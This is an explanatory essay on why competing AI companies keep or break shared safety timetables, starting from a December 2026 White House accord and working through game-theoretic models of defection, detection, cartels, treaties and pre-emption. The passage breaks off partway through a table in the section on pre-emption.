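# Joint timetables among competing AI companies: when shared dates hold and why they break

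## What a joint timetable is and what counts as breaking it

On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The accord previously had no firm deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

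A joint timetable is a set of dated steps that competing organisations each agree to take, and the six companies now have a small one. The organisations may be firms or states, a government may bring them together, and the agreement need not be legally binding. It does need a date, a step and more than one party, and many announcements that resemble a joint timetable lack one of these. *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* (Robinson, 2026) reports that nine technology companies, several of them rivals, jointly backed a US government call to replace older encryption "as soon as possible", but without a date none of them can be late. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that AI development needs to slow down, but they set no date for anyone to start. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the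 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers a delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November, which has a date but involves no other party. If Anthropic cut the delay to three weeks, it would break its word to the public but not an agreement with a rival.

### Waiting dates and completion deadlines

A waiting date is a shared date before which nobody may act. If two families who share a plum tree agree that nobody picks before 1 September, whoever picks in August breaks the agreement and takes fruit that the other family had left to ripen. A completion deadline is a shared date by which everybody must have done something. If neighbours along a river agree that each will raise the flood bank behind their own house by 1 October, a neighbour who finishes in July breaks nothing and may even encourage the rest. A neighbour who still has no bank in November has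 broken the agreement and left a gap through which water can reach the whole street.

Moving early therefore breaks a waiting date but can strengthen a completion deadline. A party can break a waiting date by acting on any day before it expires, but it can miss a completion deadline only once the day arrives. In practice, though, a party that has not started a year's work with a month left has already missed the deadline. Waiting is also harder to prove than progress toward a deadline, because a company that has hired an auditor can name the auditor, while a company that is waiting has to convince its rivals that nothing is happening in buildings they cannot enter.

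The dates of 3 December are completion deadlines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed a wait. According to Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wants Congress to make every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time) wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. If rivals agreed to this among themselves, they would have a waiting date set by an event instead of the calendar. Some promises mix deadlines and waits. A promise not to launch a product until an audit is complete makes everyone wait, but each company can shorten its own wait by hurrying the audit.

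### Defection, slippage, exit and early dates

Defection is breaking an agreement to gain on those who keep it. A signatory of the accord would be defecting if it hired no auditor and spent the money and staff time on its next model. Slippage is missing a date through delay or a loose reading of the promise, without openly leaving the agreement. The December wording leaves a lot of room for slippage. CNA reported that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January, and the "critical areas" that their new controls must monitor still lack a full definition, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could monitor very little and still report on time that it had done what it promised.

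Exit is openly leaving an agreement, with or without notice. Three months' notice gives the other companies time to adjust their plans, while a company that leaves on the morning of a product launch harms its rivals about as much as a secret defector does. A company may also stay in an agreement and owe nothing under it. Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down that applied only if every rival did the same. This is a conditional commitment, and a company that continues at full speed because a rival has not joined has neither defected nor left.

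Defection differs from slippage in motive, which outsiders seldom see. A late audit looks the same to them whether the auditor fell ill or the company never meant to hire one. They have to judge by whether the company warned the others before the date, whether it accepted a new date, and what it gained in the meantime. The distinction matters because more time or clearer wording may fix slippage, but a defector would exploit the extra time.

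An early unilateral date is one that a party sets for itself ahead of the shared date. Under a waiting date, it amounts to announcing a breach. Under a completion deadline, it seems harmless, though it can put pressure on rivals. Suppose several firms agree to replace an unsafe component by 2029, and one finishes in 2027. Its sales staff tell every customer, and its rivals, who had planned on two more years, now have to hurry. (Something close to this happened in December 2026, when Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, moved its own deadline for quantum-resistant encryption from 2029 to 2027.) Has the early firm defected?

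A firm that finishes early has not defected if the firms promised to finish by 2029. Defection requires both a breach and a gain. The early firm has gained on its rivals and upset their plans without consulting them, but it has kept its promise. The rivals may still take until 2029 if they are willing to be compared unfavorably with it.

Amodei uses this kind of pressure deliberately. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own recollection, and he has a stake in the claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence. Even if Mowshowitz is right, he is objecting to the side effects of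 leading by example, which are not a reason to call the leader a defector.

Other facts would change the verdict. If the systems had to switch over together to keep working, the firms would have needed a waiting date as well, and the early firm might have broken it. If a rival skipped its tests to catch up, that rival would be the one slipping, whatever had provoked it. And if the firms were competing over the step itself, such as the release of a new model, a deadline to finish would not restrain them, because each would already be trying to finish first.

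### Two basic games

Game theorists use small payoff tables to describe the temptation to break an agreement. Here, two firms, A and B, each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep a joint timetable or break it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

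| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps to the timetable, A gets 3 by keeping to it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping to it and 1 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking it in either case. The same is true for B, so both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual breaking is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither firm could do better by changing its choice alone. The same result follows from any payoffs that rank the lone breaker first, mutual keepers second, mutual breakers third and the lone keeper last.

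Trust does not help here. If A thinks B will keep the timetable with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 3*p* to A and breaking it is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Breaking it is better by 1 + *p*, so the temptation grows as A becomes more confident that B will keep it.

In an assurance game, each side prefers to keep the agreement if it expects the other to keep it. Philosophers often illustrate this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms also counts a variant as a stag hunt. In this variant, a hare hunter does better when the other hunter goes after the stag, because they aren't competing for hares. The payoffs below follow this variant.

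| Assurance game | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A breaks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria. If both firms keep, neither wants to change, since 4 beats 3. If both break, neither wants to change either, since 2 beats 0. What A should do depends on what A expects of B. Keeping is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and breaking is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. A does at least as well by keeping when

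4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3.

A firm that thinks its rival is as likely to break the date as to keep it will break the date itself, even though both firms would most prefer that they both keep it. Fear that the rival will break the date is enough to end the agreement, even if neither firm wants to get ahead of the other.

Unlike the result for the prisoner's dilemma, the 2/3 threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If the lone keeper got 1 instead of 0, say because its safety work had some value of its own, the threshold would fall to 1/2. A reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, uses the name "assurance game" for a milder version with payoffs of 10, 5, 2 and 0, for which the same calculation gives only 2/7. If a single breaker spoils the result for every keeper, each company needs more confidence in each of the others as more companies sign. With six companies,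 each needs a probability of 2/3 that all five others will keep. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must be about 92 per cent sure of each.

Finishing early also has different effects in the two games. Suppose A finishes first and B can see that A has kept the agreement. In the assurance game, B keeps it too, because B gets 4 for keeping it and 3 for breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 3 for keeping it and 5 for breaking it, so B breaks it and A gains nothing by finishing early.

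A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose customers punish a firm that breaks the date while its rival keeps it, lowering its payoff by 3, but punish no one when both break. The lone breaker's payoff falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 for mutual keeping, and the threshold in the resulting assurance game is 1/2. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) claims that in the real world all the standard solutions to prisoner's dilemmas lead to assurance games, in which coordination is still difficult. "All" is probably too strong, since a penalty of 3 on every breaker would make keeping the better choice whatever the rival did. But when the penalty depends on what the others do, the firms still have to trust each other to keep the date.

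Waiting dates correspond only loosely to the prisoner's dilemma, and completion deadlines only loosely to the assurance game, because the game depends on the firms' payoffs. A firm that skips a costly audit due by a completion deadline may gain whatever its rivals do, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Two firms that both dread an accident may each be content to wait if the other waits, which resembles an assurance game. Researchers disagree about what the payoffs are for AI companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases the risks to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race too. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell and colleagues think that many companies would like to run lower risks than competition allows, and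 would develop AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too, which is close to an assurance game. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh get both patterns from one model of two firms that share the risk of a disaster. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is high, only pacing is (slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up), and in between the firms may settle into either. On this reasoning, the same two companies could move from one game to the other as their view of the danger changes.

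### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use game theory to work out what follows from given payoffs, including in repeated play, but not which payoffs a real board of directors has in mind. In laboratory experiments they can change one condition at a time and watch how people choose, but the stakes are small and the researchers set the payoffs. In the AI-race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1 each, so careful pairs earn more overall only if the maximum risk that a player can build up exceeds about 13 per cent. Statistical studies cover many agreements and can reveal which features go with a long life, but those features may not be the cause, and a study of cartels, for example, can usually include only those that the authorities caught. Case histories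 give the order of events in detail, often with the participants' own reasons, but nobody can rerun a case without the feature that seems to explain it, and historians write more about famous successes and failures than about dull agreements. Legal cases provide documents and sworn testimony about what firms agreed, and rulings on what they may agree, but only for disputes that reached a court or a regulator. The AI companies' own record is the most direct evidence but also the shortest, and the companies wrote much of it themselves. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run it postponed, or will see the day the run starts. The same commentary accepts that something did move, because Anthropic also reported a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

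## Game theory on when rivals keep an agreement

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both firms break the agreement, but companies that share a timetable usually expect to deal with each other again. A firm that breaks the timetable this month may lose its rivals' cooperation for years, and that loss can outweigh the gain from breaking it. The threat of losing cooperation is weaker when rivals take a long time to notice a breach, and in a large group they may not be willing to carry it out.

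### Repetition and the speed of detection

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section every month, with no fixed end. Each month, a firm gets *T* = 5 if it alone breaks the agreement, *R* = 3 if both keep it, and *P* = 1 if both break it. Both firms follow a strategy that game theorists call Grim, in which a firm keeps the agreement until it discovers that the other has broken it, then breaks it in every later month.

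Each firm values a payoff next month at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. This fraction, called the discount factor, rises with the firm's patience and falls with the chance that the contest will be over by next month. A firm that values next month's money at 0.99 of today's, and sees a 10 per cent chance each month that the contest will end, has a *d* of 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89.

If A always keeps the agreement, it gets *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) today. If A breaks it and the breach stays hidden for *k* months, A gets *T* in each of those months and *P* in every month after them, which is worth

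*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) + *d*ᵏ × *P*/(1 − *d*).

Multiply both sums by 1 − *d*, and keeping is at least as good as breaking when *R* ≥ *T* − *d*ᵏ(*T* − *P*), that is, when

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4. If B discovers a breach after one month, A keeps the agreement as long as its *d* is at least 0.50. The minimum rises to 0.71 if discovery takes two months, and to 0.89 if it takes six. The firm in the example above is right at the limit when breaches stay hidden for six months, and would cheat if they stayed hidden for seven.

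Inspection can therefore make up for a board of directors' lack of patience, which nobody can change. An inspector who cuts the lag in detecting a violation from six months to one lowers the patience the agreement needs from 0.89 to 0.50. Inspection matters most for waiting dates, because they are harder to check than completion deadlines.

Repetition makes it possible, but not certain, that firms will keep the agreement. If each firm expects the other to break it every month, both will break it forever, because neither gains by keeping it alone. Barrett (1998) complains in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that theorists who use the single game cannot explain why countries ever cooperate, and that the endlessly repeated game leaves theorists unable to explain why cooperation ever fails.

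### A known last day

The calculation assumed that neither firm knew which month would be the last. Suppose instead that both know their dealings will end in December. In December, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both break the agreement, as they would in a single game. In November, both know that the agreement will be broken in December whatever they do, so they have no reason to keep it and break it then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier month, so both firms break the agreement as early as January.

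Slow detection makes the problem worse. If breaches stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats in July won't be found out until the year is over, so it is as tempted to cheat in July as it would be in the last month.

If two companies expect to want each other's help in the following year, perhaps over a shared standard or another pause, each still has something to lose in December, when the current pause ends. Tying the end to an unpredictable event also avoids the problem, because the companies don't know in advance which month will be the last. In that case, *d* has to include the chance that the pause ends.

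Backward induction also requires that breach be the only outcome both sides can expect when the game is played once. In the assurance game of the previous section, a firm that expects its rival to keep the agreement gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it, even in the last month. Two firms that trust each other to keep it in December therefore have no reason to cheat in November. A fixed end date does much less harm when firms fear being let down than when they want to get ahead.

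Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the argument depends on each firm being sure that the other reasons in the same way. Take a twelve-month pause with no discounting and immediate detection. Suppose B might be a firm that keeps its word until A breaks, and then never cooperates again. Against such a firm, A gets 16 by breaking at once (5 in the first month and 1 in each of the other eleven) and 38 by waiting until the last month (3 in each of the first eleven and 5 in the last). If B is instead a firm that would break first, waiting until B's first breach leaves A at most 3 worse off than breaking at once. Waiting is therefore better if A thinks there is at least a 12 per cent chance that B is the kind that keeps its word. Both firms may still cheat near the end, but the pause could hold for most of the year.

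### Breaches that win for good

Grim deters a firm only if the firm will still need its rivals after they find out. Suppose that by the time a breach comes to light, there is a probability *w* that the breaker has moved so far ahead that it collects *T* for ever, whatever the others do. Only in the remaining cases does it fall back to *P*. The condition becomes

(1 − *w*) × *d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

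If *w* is 0.3 and the others find out after a month, the firm needs a *d* of 0.71 instead of 0.50. Once *w* passes 0.5, no amount of patience is enough. A longer delay in detection probably makes the agreement harder to keep, because it both postpones the punishment and gives the breaker more time to build a permanent lead.

In this calculation, a company's beliefs about the value of a lead matter more than the facts. Two companies might keep a pause for years if both think a three-month lead would soon disappear, but the pause could collapse within a week if one came to think such a lead would be decisive. Fear that a rival has reached this conclusion is a separate reason to break the pause, which the theory of pre-emption covers.

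### Why good times are dangerous

The temptation to break an agreement can also change from month to month. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) models firms that tacitly agree to keep prices high while demand rises and falls. Each firm sees the month's demand before setting its price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole market for a month, after which all the firms compete and none makes a profit. The gain from undercutting therefore depends on current demand, while the loss depends on average future demand.

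Suppose two firms each earn 1 in a slack month and 3 in a boom month at the agreed price, and the two kinds of month are equally likely. A firm that undercuts its rival also takes the rival's share, so it gains an extra 1 in a slack month or 3 in a boom. It then loses an average of 2 in every later month, which is worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, where *d* is the present value of 1 earned next month. This loss is at least as large as the gain from undercutting in a boom only if *d* is at least 0.60.

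Firms with a *d* of 0.55 could keep the full price in slack months but not in booms. The best they can do is cut the agreed price in a boom until each earns about 1.57 instead of 3, so that a firm gains less by breaking the agreement. Similarly, a company might be most tempted to break a pause just after a technical breakthrough, when a head start is worth most. A pause that allowed some extra work then might survive where a stricter one would not.

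The result depends on booms being brief. If high demand today meant high demand next year, the loss from punishment would grow along with the gain from cheating. In their earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner also argued against a common belief that price wars happen in recessions. They cited the American railways of the 1880s, the car industry of the 1950s and the price of cement, which tended to fall when the economy grew. A later test on manufacturing industries, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, gave their theory only partial support. It found little sign of price wars in booms or in recessions, though prices moved against the business cycle more in industries with high profit margins than in others.

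### False alarms

The analysis so far assumes that firms make no mistakes about each other. In practice, a company that suspects a rival of secret training may have only a power bill, a hiring notice or a rumour to go on. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, examine a similar problem in a cartel whose members agree to limit output but can see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has overproduced or that demand has fallen.

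The cartel members agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to limiting output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out because demand is sometimes low. The firms fight them even though they know that no member has cheated.

To keep their agreement, firms have to punish each other when prices are low, even when they all know that nobody cheated. Otherwise a member could overproduce without risk, and the firms would no longer have good reason to believe that everyone was complying. They can make price wars rarer by limiting output a little less strictly, which reduces both the temptation to cheat and the profit from the agreement.

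The monthly game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 gives an idea of the cost. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability *f* in a month when both firms keep the agreement and with probability *g* when one breaks it, and that the agreement ends for good at the first alarm. Until then, keeping earns each firm 2 a month more than mutual breaking, which is worth 2/(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)). A breach earns 2 at once and raises the chance of losing this stream by *g* − *f*. Keeping is at least as good when

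*d*(1 + *g* − 2*f*) ≥ 1.

With perfect alarms (*g* = 1, *f* = 0) this gives the familiar 0.50. If the alarm catches 60 per cent of breaches and sounds falsely in 10 per cent of honest months, the minimum rises to 0.71, and an agreement that nobody breaks still lasts only ten months on average. Shorter punishments like Green and Porter's would keep the agreement from ending but deter less.

Green and Porter limit their model to stable industries in which firms choose only how much to produce, know each other's costs, and watch a shared but unreliable signal. Firms in the model also can't punish one suspect without punishing everyone. Green and Porter note that where a few large contracts are awarded and the bidders are publicly announced, the other firms can identify anyone who bids out of turn, so they don't need to punish on false alarms. A completion deadline with a public register of audits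 would be closer to this contract case, while an agreement to wait until a set date would be closer to the model's cartel because companies could more easily break it in secret.

### Who pays when many benefit

When there are more than two rivals, some may benefit from an agreement without joining it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argues that a group whose members would all gain from something may fail to provide it, since each member would rather leave that to the others. He makes an exception for what he calls a privileged group, in which at least one member gains so much that it would provide the thing alone.

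If a set of safety tests costs 10 to develop and is worth 30 to an industry, a firm with 40 per cent of the industry gets 12 of that benefit and will develop the tests even if nobody helps. If the industry consists of five equal firms, each gets 6 and none will act alone, but two of them could share the cost and each gain 1. Olson calls this an intermediate group, which may or may not succeed, and whose members notice if one of them fails to contribute. In an industry of a hundred equal firms, each gets 0.3, and at least 34 would have to share the cost before any of them gained. No one would notice if a single firm dropped out, so each has little reason to stay in.

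Olson adds that larger groups are harder to organise, and that members asked to start will keep bargaining, hoping to spread the burden. Small members also tend to exploit large ones. In the first example, the firm with 40 per cent pays everything, and its rivals receive 18 of the 30 for free.

Olson thinks a large group will usually act only under coercion or with what he calls selective incentives, which reward those who contribute or punish those who don't. Cheaper insurance for audited companies would be a selective incentive, since a company could get it only by being audited itself.

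The effect of group size depends partly on whether members have to divide the benefit. In the safety-test example, if the firms split a fixed benefit of 30, each firm's share shrinks as the number of firms grows. But a thousand firms can read the same published test without using it up. Esteban and Ray (2001) report the view that a larger group will provide more of a purely public benefit when nobody can be excluded from it. They say supporters of this view had not formally proved it.

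### Stable cartels

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) examines how many firms will stay in an agreement that also benefits outsiders. In its model, a cartel sets a price and the remaining firms, called the fringe, sell as much as they like at that price. Cartel members have to hold back output to keep the price up, so a fringe firm always earns more than a member with the same costs.

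Some members may still stay, because each departure lowers the price, and a firm that leaves a small cartel may lose more from the lower price than it gains from selling more. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. They prove that with a finite number of identical firms, there is always a cartel that is both. One can find such a cartel by starting with a single firm and adding others until the next one would rather stay out. No member would gain by leaving at that size, because the last firm to join was better off joining and all the firms are identical.

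The stable cartel may achieve very little. In the paper's numerical example, it has three members whether the industry has four firms or four thousand. For an industry of ten under full competition, the paper's formulas give a price of 0.500 and a profit of 0.125 per firm. A cartel of three raises the price only to 0.512, with members earning 0.128 and outsiders 0.131. If all ten joined, the price would reach 0.667 and each would earn 0.167, but any one of them could earn more by leaving.

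The result depends on one firm's departure noticeably affecting the price. In a market of countless tiny firms it does not, so every member leaves and no cartel is stable.

### Ten parties and a treaty

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asks the same question about treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. He finds that they do little when many countries share the resource. The linear model in his 1998 paper shows why using ordinary arithmetic.

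Suppose ten companies could each take a safety step that costs 1. A company that takes it gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. A company acting alone would spend 1 and get back 0.3, so it would not take the step. If *n* companies comply, each complier gets 0.3*n* − 1 and each outsider gets 0.3*n*.

| Companies complying | Each complier gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
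| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | no outsiders |

In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together what is best for their group, and outsiders choose for themselves. Three signatories would lose 0.1 each by complying, so they agree to do nothing. Four gain 0.2 each, so they comply. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop complying and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0. If a fifth joins, its payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.5. The agreement is therefore stable with four signatories, the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit (1/0.3).

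In the model, four of the ten companies join the agreement and net 0.2 each, while the six outsiders get 1.2 each. If all ten complied, each would get 2. Every company wants the agreement to exist but would rather be one of the six outsiders, and the model doesn't determine which four join.

The fourth member stays because the other three would abandon the agreement if it left. If the three were so committed to safety that they would carry on at a loss, the fourth would leave and collect a payoff of 0.9. A reputation for doing the right thing regardless of what others do can therefore make it harder to hold partners to an agreement.

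Cheaper or more valuable steps make things worse, in a sense. With the cost still at 1, changing the benefit gives these results:

| Benefit to each company per complier | Stable number of signatories | Total gain at that number | Total gain if all ten comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

All ten companies sign when there is almost nothing to gain from cooperating, but only two sign when there is a great deal to gain. When the benefit is large, a few companies find it worthwhile to go ahead alone, and the rest, knowing this, stay out. Barrett concludes that all 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains are small. If every company signs a joint timetable at once, the timetable may ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

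Barrett argues that threats of punishment in later rounds would not keep the other six in the agreement, because the group would not carry them out. Suppose all ten companies are complying and one cheats for a month. Under Grim, the other nine would stop complying for ever and get nothing, even though all ten could agree to start again. Under a milder strategy, the cheat must comply for a month while the others do not, before everybody resumes. During that month the nine would get 0.3 each from the cheat's compliance, but they would get 2 each if they forgave it at once. The cheat can therefore count on being forgiven.

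In a group of four, the three punishers would get 0.3 by punishing and 0.2 by forgiving, so they would punish. In a group of five, the punishers would get 0.3 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so they would forgive, and the threat fails again. The limit is therefore also four under this approach. Assuming that signatories always keep their word makes no difference here, because a threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving would also stop it from cheating.

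The companies could solve the problem with a selective incentive. A company that complies spends 1 and gets back 0.3 whatever the others do, so staying out saves it 0.7. A benefit worth more than 0.7, reserved for companies that comply, would bring in all ten. A penalty of the same size on outsiders would also work if the members were willing to impose it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy.

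These results assume identical parties, a benefit that grows linearly, and no outside enforcer. Barrett warns against applying the theory to firms without adjustment. Firms that can legally cooperate can sign a contract and sue whoever breaks it, which countries cannot easily do. If cooperation is illegal, firms may be unable to negotiate openly, which makes it less plausible that they would choose what is best for the group.

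### Minimum participation clauses

The ten companies might agree that nobody has to do anything until all ten have signed. Any one company can then block the agreement by refusing. If the other nine have signed, a company gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any other company stays out, signing makes no difference, because the agreement never takes effect. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing and sometimes better, and the number of companies that comply rises from four to ten.

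The agreement's weakness is that if nine companies sign and the tenth refuses, the nine must abandon it and get nothing, though they could get 1.7 each by going ahead without the tenth. If the tenth company expects them to rewrite the clause, it will hold out for the 2.7 that an outsider gets. Others can reason the same way, so the number of signatories falls to four, where the companies began. At four, the remaining signatories really would give up if one more left.

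A company may also hold out for payment. If the tenth company complied, the other nine would gain 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total, while the tenth would be 0.7 worse off. The nine could pay it 1 to comply, and all ten would be better off. But if the last company to sign gets paid, other companies have a reason to sign last next time.

The clause therefore works only if the parties cannot easily lower the threshold afterwards. A law might prevent the agreement from taking effect without every signature, or the step might be useless unless all ten take it, as when a single unsecured link exposes a whole network. In the second case, the other nine would gain nothing by going ahead without the tenth, so their threat to walk away is credible.

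Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum participation clauses require. If these clauses deterred free-riding by making every signature decisive, membership would stop at the minimum. He suspects that in most treaties the clause only assures early signatories that they will not have to act alone. This assurance helps in an assurance game, where the parties want to comply if enough others do, but it would not bring in a company that prefers to stay outside.

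A lower threshold also has a drawback, which is that companies will compete to stay out. If the clause requires seven signatures, the seven members get 1.1 each and the three outsiders get 2.1 each. A threshold of ten avoids this contest, but a single withdrawal is enough to defeat it. If each company has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out for an unrelated reason, such as a takeover, the chance that all ten sign is only 60 per cent, while the chance that at least seven do is 99.9 per cent.

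### Promises that depend on others

Companies can get a similar result without a treaty if each makes a conditional commitment, promising to take the step if named others do. If a court would enforce the promises, two firms could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Once both have promised, neither can break the agreement while the other keeps it, so each can expect a payoff of 3 instead of 1. Without enforcement, the promises are only statements of how each firm intends to respond, and whether it does still depends on the earlier condition on patience and detection.

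If company A promises to pause when company B pauses, and B promises to pause when A does, both can carry on at full speed indefinitely without breaking their word, because neither condition has been met. The agreement needs to specify what starts the pause, such as a rule that once both have signed, both will pause on 1 March.

The willing companies must also be able to meet the conditions among themselves. Suppose nine companies each promise to comply if all nine others do, and the tenth never makes a promise. No company then has to comply, even though nine were willing. Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down had this weakness because it applied only if every rival did the same, so any one rival could stop it from taking effect. If each of the nine had required only six others to comply, they could have gone ahead and received 1.7 each. But the tenth would have received 2.7 without complying,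 and a few of the nine might have noticed that they too could stay out.

Companies can all accept a condition and still disagree about whether it has been met. A company under pressure to launch a product has a reason to conclude that a rival has broken the pause, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether the suspicion is honest or an excuse. If each company has promised to pause only while all the others do, one accusation can release every company from its promise.

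The risk grows quickly with the number of companies. Suppose each of six companies has a 2 per cent chance each month of appearing to break the agreement, whether or not it has. The chance that at least one will appear to break it within a year is 77 per cent. The companies could reduce this risk by letting an outside body decide whether the condition still holds, and by requiring a few weeks' notice before anyone acts on an accusation. But the notice period also gives a real cheat a few more weeks, which lengthens the lag *k* in the first calculation.

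### When a few adopters bring the rest

In Barrett's treaty model, the companies that comply first give the others no reason to follow. A technical standard can give them one, because a company that keeps the old standard may benefit little from those that have switched. In 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed how firms switch standards, including the bandwagon that can follow when the first few move.

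Whether all ten companies comply can depend on how many start. Suppose complying still costs a company 1 and gives it a benefit of 0.3 per complier, but outsiders get only 0.1 per complier. With four compliers, an outsider gets 0.4 by staying out and 0.5 by joining, so it joins. That makes joining more attractive to the next company, and so on until all ten comply and get 2 each. A company that then left would get only 0.9. With three compliers, however, an outsider gets 0.3 by staying out and 0.2 by joining, so no outsider joins unless it expects others to follow.

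If companies decide one after another, cannot reverse their choice and know each other's payoffs, even the first will adopt the standard. It knows that the last company will adopt if at least four others have, that the one before it will adopt if at least three have, and so on back to itself. This reasoning, called backward induction, destroys an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it guarantees that every company adopts the standard.

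Uncertainty can keep the bandwagon from starting. Suppose the first company believes that nobody else will move unless it does, but isn't sure that anybody will follow. It loses 0.7 if nobody follows and gains 2 if all the others do. Ignoring the cases in between, it moves only if it thinks there is at least a 26 per cent chance that all the others will follow. If each company is less confident than that, all ten keep the old standard, though they would all prefer the new one.

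Four companies that commit together take no such risk. Each gains 0.2 even if nobody follows, and once they commit, the fifth has a reason to join. They are a dominant group, meaning that their joint action settles the outcome for everyone. Two companies could do this alone if each were large enough to count for two. Under a completion deadline, such a group could help the rest finish by adopting early. Under a waiting date, the same effect could lead every company to break the agreement, since each one that starts work makes waiting less worthwhile for the others.

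Besides joining a bandwagon, firms can make their products compatible by negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, or using converters that let different products work together. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) note that the four routes differ in how likely firms are to coordinate, how long coordination takes, and how firms compete afterwards. If a large company leads, the others may avoid years of committee meetings but then have to compete on a standard that suits the leader best.

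Whether a few early movers can bring in the rest depends on what the outsiders lose by staying out. If a company's audit only makes the whole industry safer, its rivals can benefit without getting one. But if customers refuse to connect their systems to unaudited models, the rivals will want audits too, and each company that gets one will make the others want one sooner.

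## Game theory on why dates move earlier or later

Two firms that both want to keep an agreement to wait may still break it if each expects the other to move first. Economists call a move made only for this reason pre-emption. It gives the next firm a reason to move even earlier, so a shared date can end up months or years earlier than planned. In committees, dates often move later instead, because each member delays, hoping the others will give way.

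### Pre-emption

Two firms agree to launch a product in month 12, and each gets 10 if both do. If one firm launches first in an earlier month *t*, it gets 2 + *t*, since the product improves with time, and the other firm gets 6.

| Month of first launch | First firm gets | Second firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (both together) | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
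| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |

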